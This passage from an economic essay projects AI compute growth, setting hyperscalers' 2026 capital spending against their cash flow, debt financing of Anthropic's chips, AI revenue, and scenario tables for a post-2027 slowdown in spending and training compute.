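The two companies' share of the total would double in about two and a half years, reach roughly 80% in five, and reach 100% after 5.6. From then on, the companies could grow only as fast as the total.

This is a naive illustration, and the date depends on its assumptions. The five largest developers together had about 38% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If all five grew a third faster than the total, they would use all of it in 3.4 years. The date would also come sooner if the total grew more slowly. Sales of computing power have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if the installed base grew at that rate too, the two companies in the example would use all the capacity in 3.4 years instead of 5.6. In practice, the developers' growth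 would slow sooner, because cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts.

After that, the leading developers could keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year only if the whole industry's computing power grew as fast. If chips' performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, the industry's spending would have to grow 4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7-fold a year. Under You's estimate of about 30% improvement a year, spending would have to grow 3.1-fold. He expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 2.7-fold a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's world output.

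### Capital spending and cash flow

The largest cloud companies already spend more cash on construction and equipment than their businesses generate. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash they earn from customers after paying running costs. Since 2023 spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. The two trend lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026.

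The forecast was right. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left over. The table compares Epoch AI's projected dates with third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

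| Company | Projected date when spending overtakes cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion |

Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their trends implied, although a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's result included a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and the cost of building up stocks of TPUs for sale. But its free cash flow had already been negative in the second quarter, for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to Fortune (2026).

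These companies are still profitable, because accounts spread the cost of a server or building over the years it is in use. They can cover the cash shortfall by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings. Alphabet raised $85 billion from investors, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017. The five companies also cut share buybacks by 83%. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) argues that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. The rating agency S&P expects the largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

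Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traces nearly $50 billion of loans for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. The loans are part of a programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%.

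The loans are good evidence that investors will pay for computing long before a developer has the income to buy it. But lenders lent only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without Broadcom's support, and Google backs the rent on the data centres while its parent company is spending more cash than it generates. Such guarantees can't grow 2.7-fold a year for long unless the income behind them grows as fast.

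AI revenue is growing fast enough that spending on computing power could conceivably keep growing for a while. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's was above $25 billion in February. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Still, the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $72 billion, less than a tenth of what the large cloud companies expect to invest in 2026.

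A stronger version of the reply relies on faster economic growth. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do a large share of that work would justify investments of trillions of dollars. In standard economic models, growth could become ten times as fast or more if AI replaced most human labour. This is possible, in You's view, but has not happened yet, and once the leading developers run out of room to grow their share, fourfold growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. Carey had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about whether the faster trend could continue for more than a decade.

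### What a slowdown would look like

Financial analysts expect the large cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been much too low. The consensus for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

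The table shows what would happen if the forecast were right. It assumes that sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold in 2026, that spending rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays there, that chips' performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, and that owners retire no chips. Quantities are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Growth in spending | Chips sold | Installed base at end of year | Growth in installed base |
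|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.7-fold | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 1.9-fold | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 1.4-fold | 70 | 124 | 2.3-fold |
| 2028 | none | 105 | 228 | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | none | 156 | 384 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | none | 233 | 617 | 1.6-fold |

Installed AI computing power would still grow about 30-fold in five years even if spending stopped rising after 2027. In You's view, there is also no reason to expect progress to stall in 2029, because a constant budget keeps adding chips, the chips keep improving, and developers can keep training new models with the computing power they have.

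The compute used in the largest training runs could grow faster than the installed base for some time if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to a single run. After that, with the length of runs no longer increasing, it would grow only as fast as the base, whose growth would itself approach the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that training compute will grow a third to a quarter as fast after 2027–2029 as it does now. Growth would slow from the essay's starting figure of 3.55-fold a year to between 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold, about the pace of Moore's law. The essay estimates that at that rate, an increase as large as that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.
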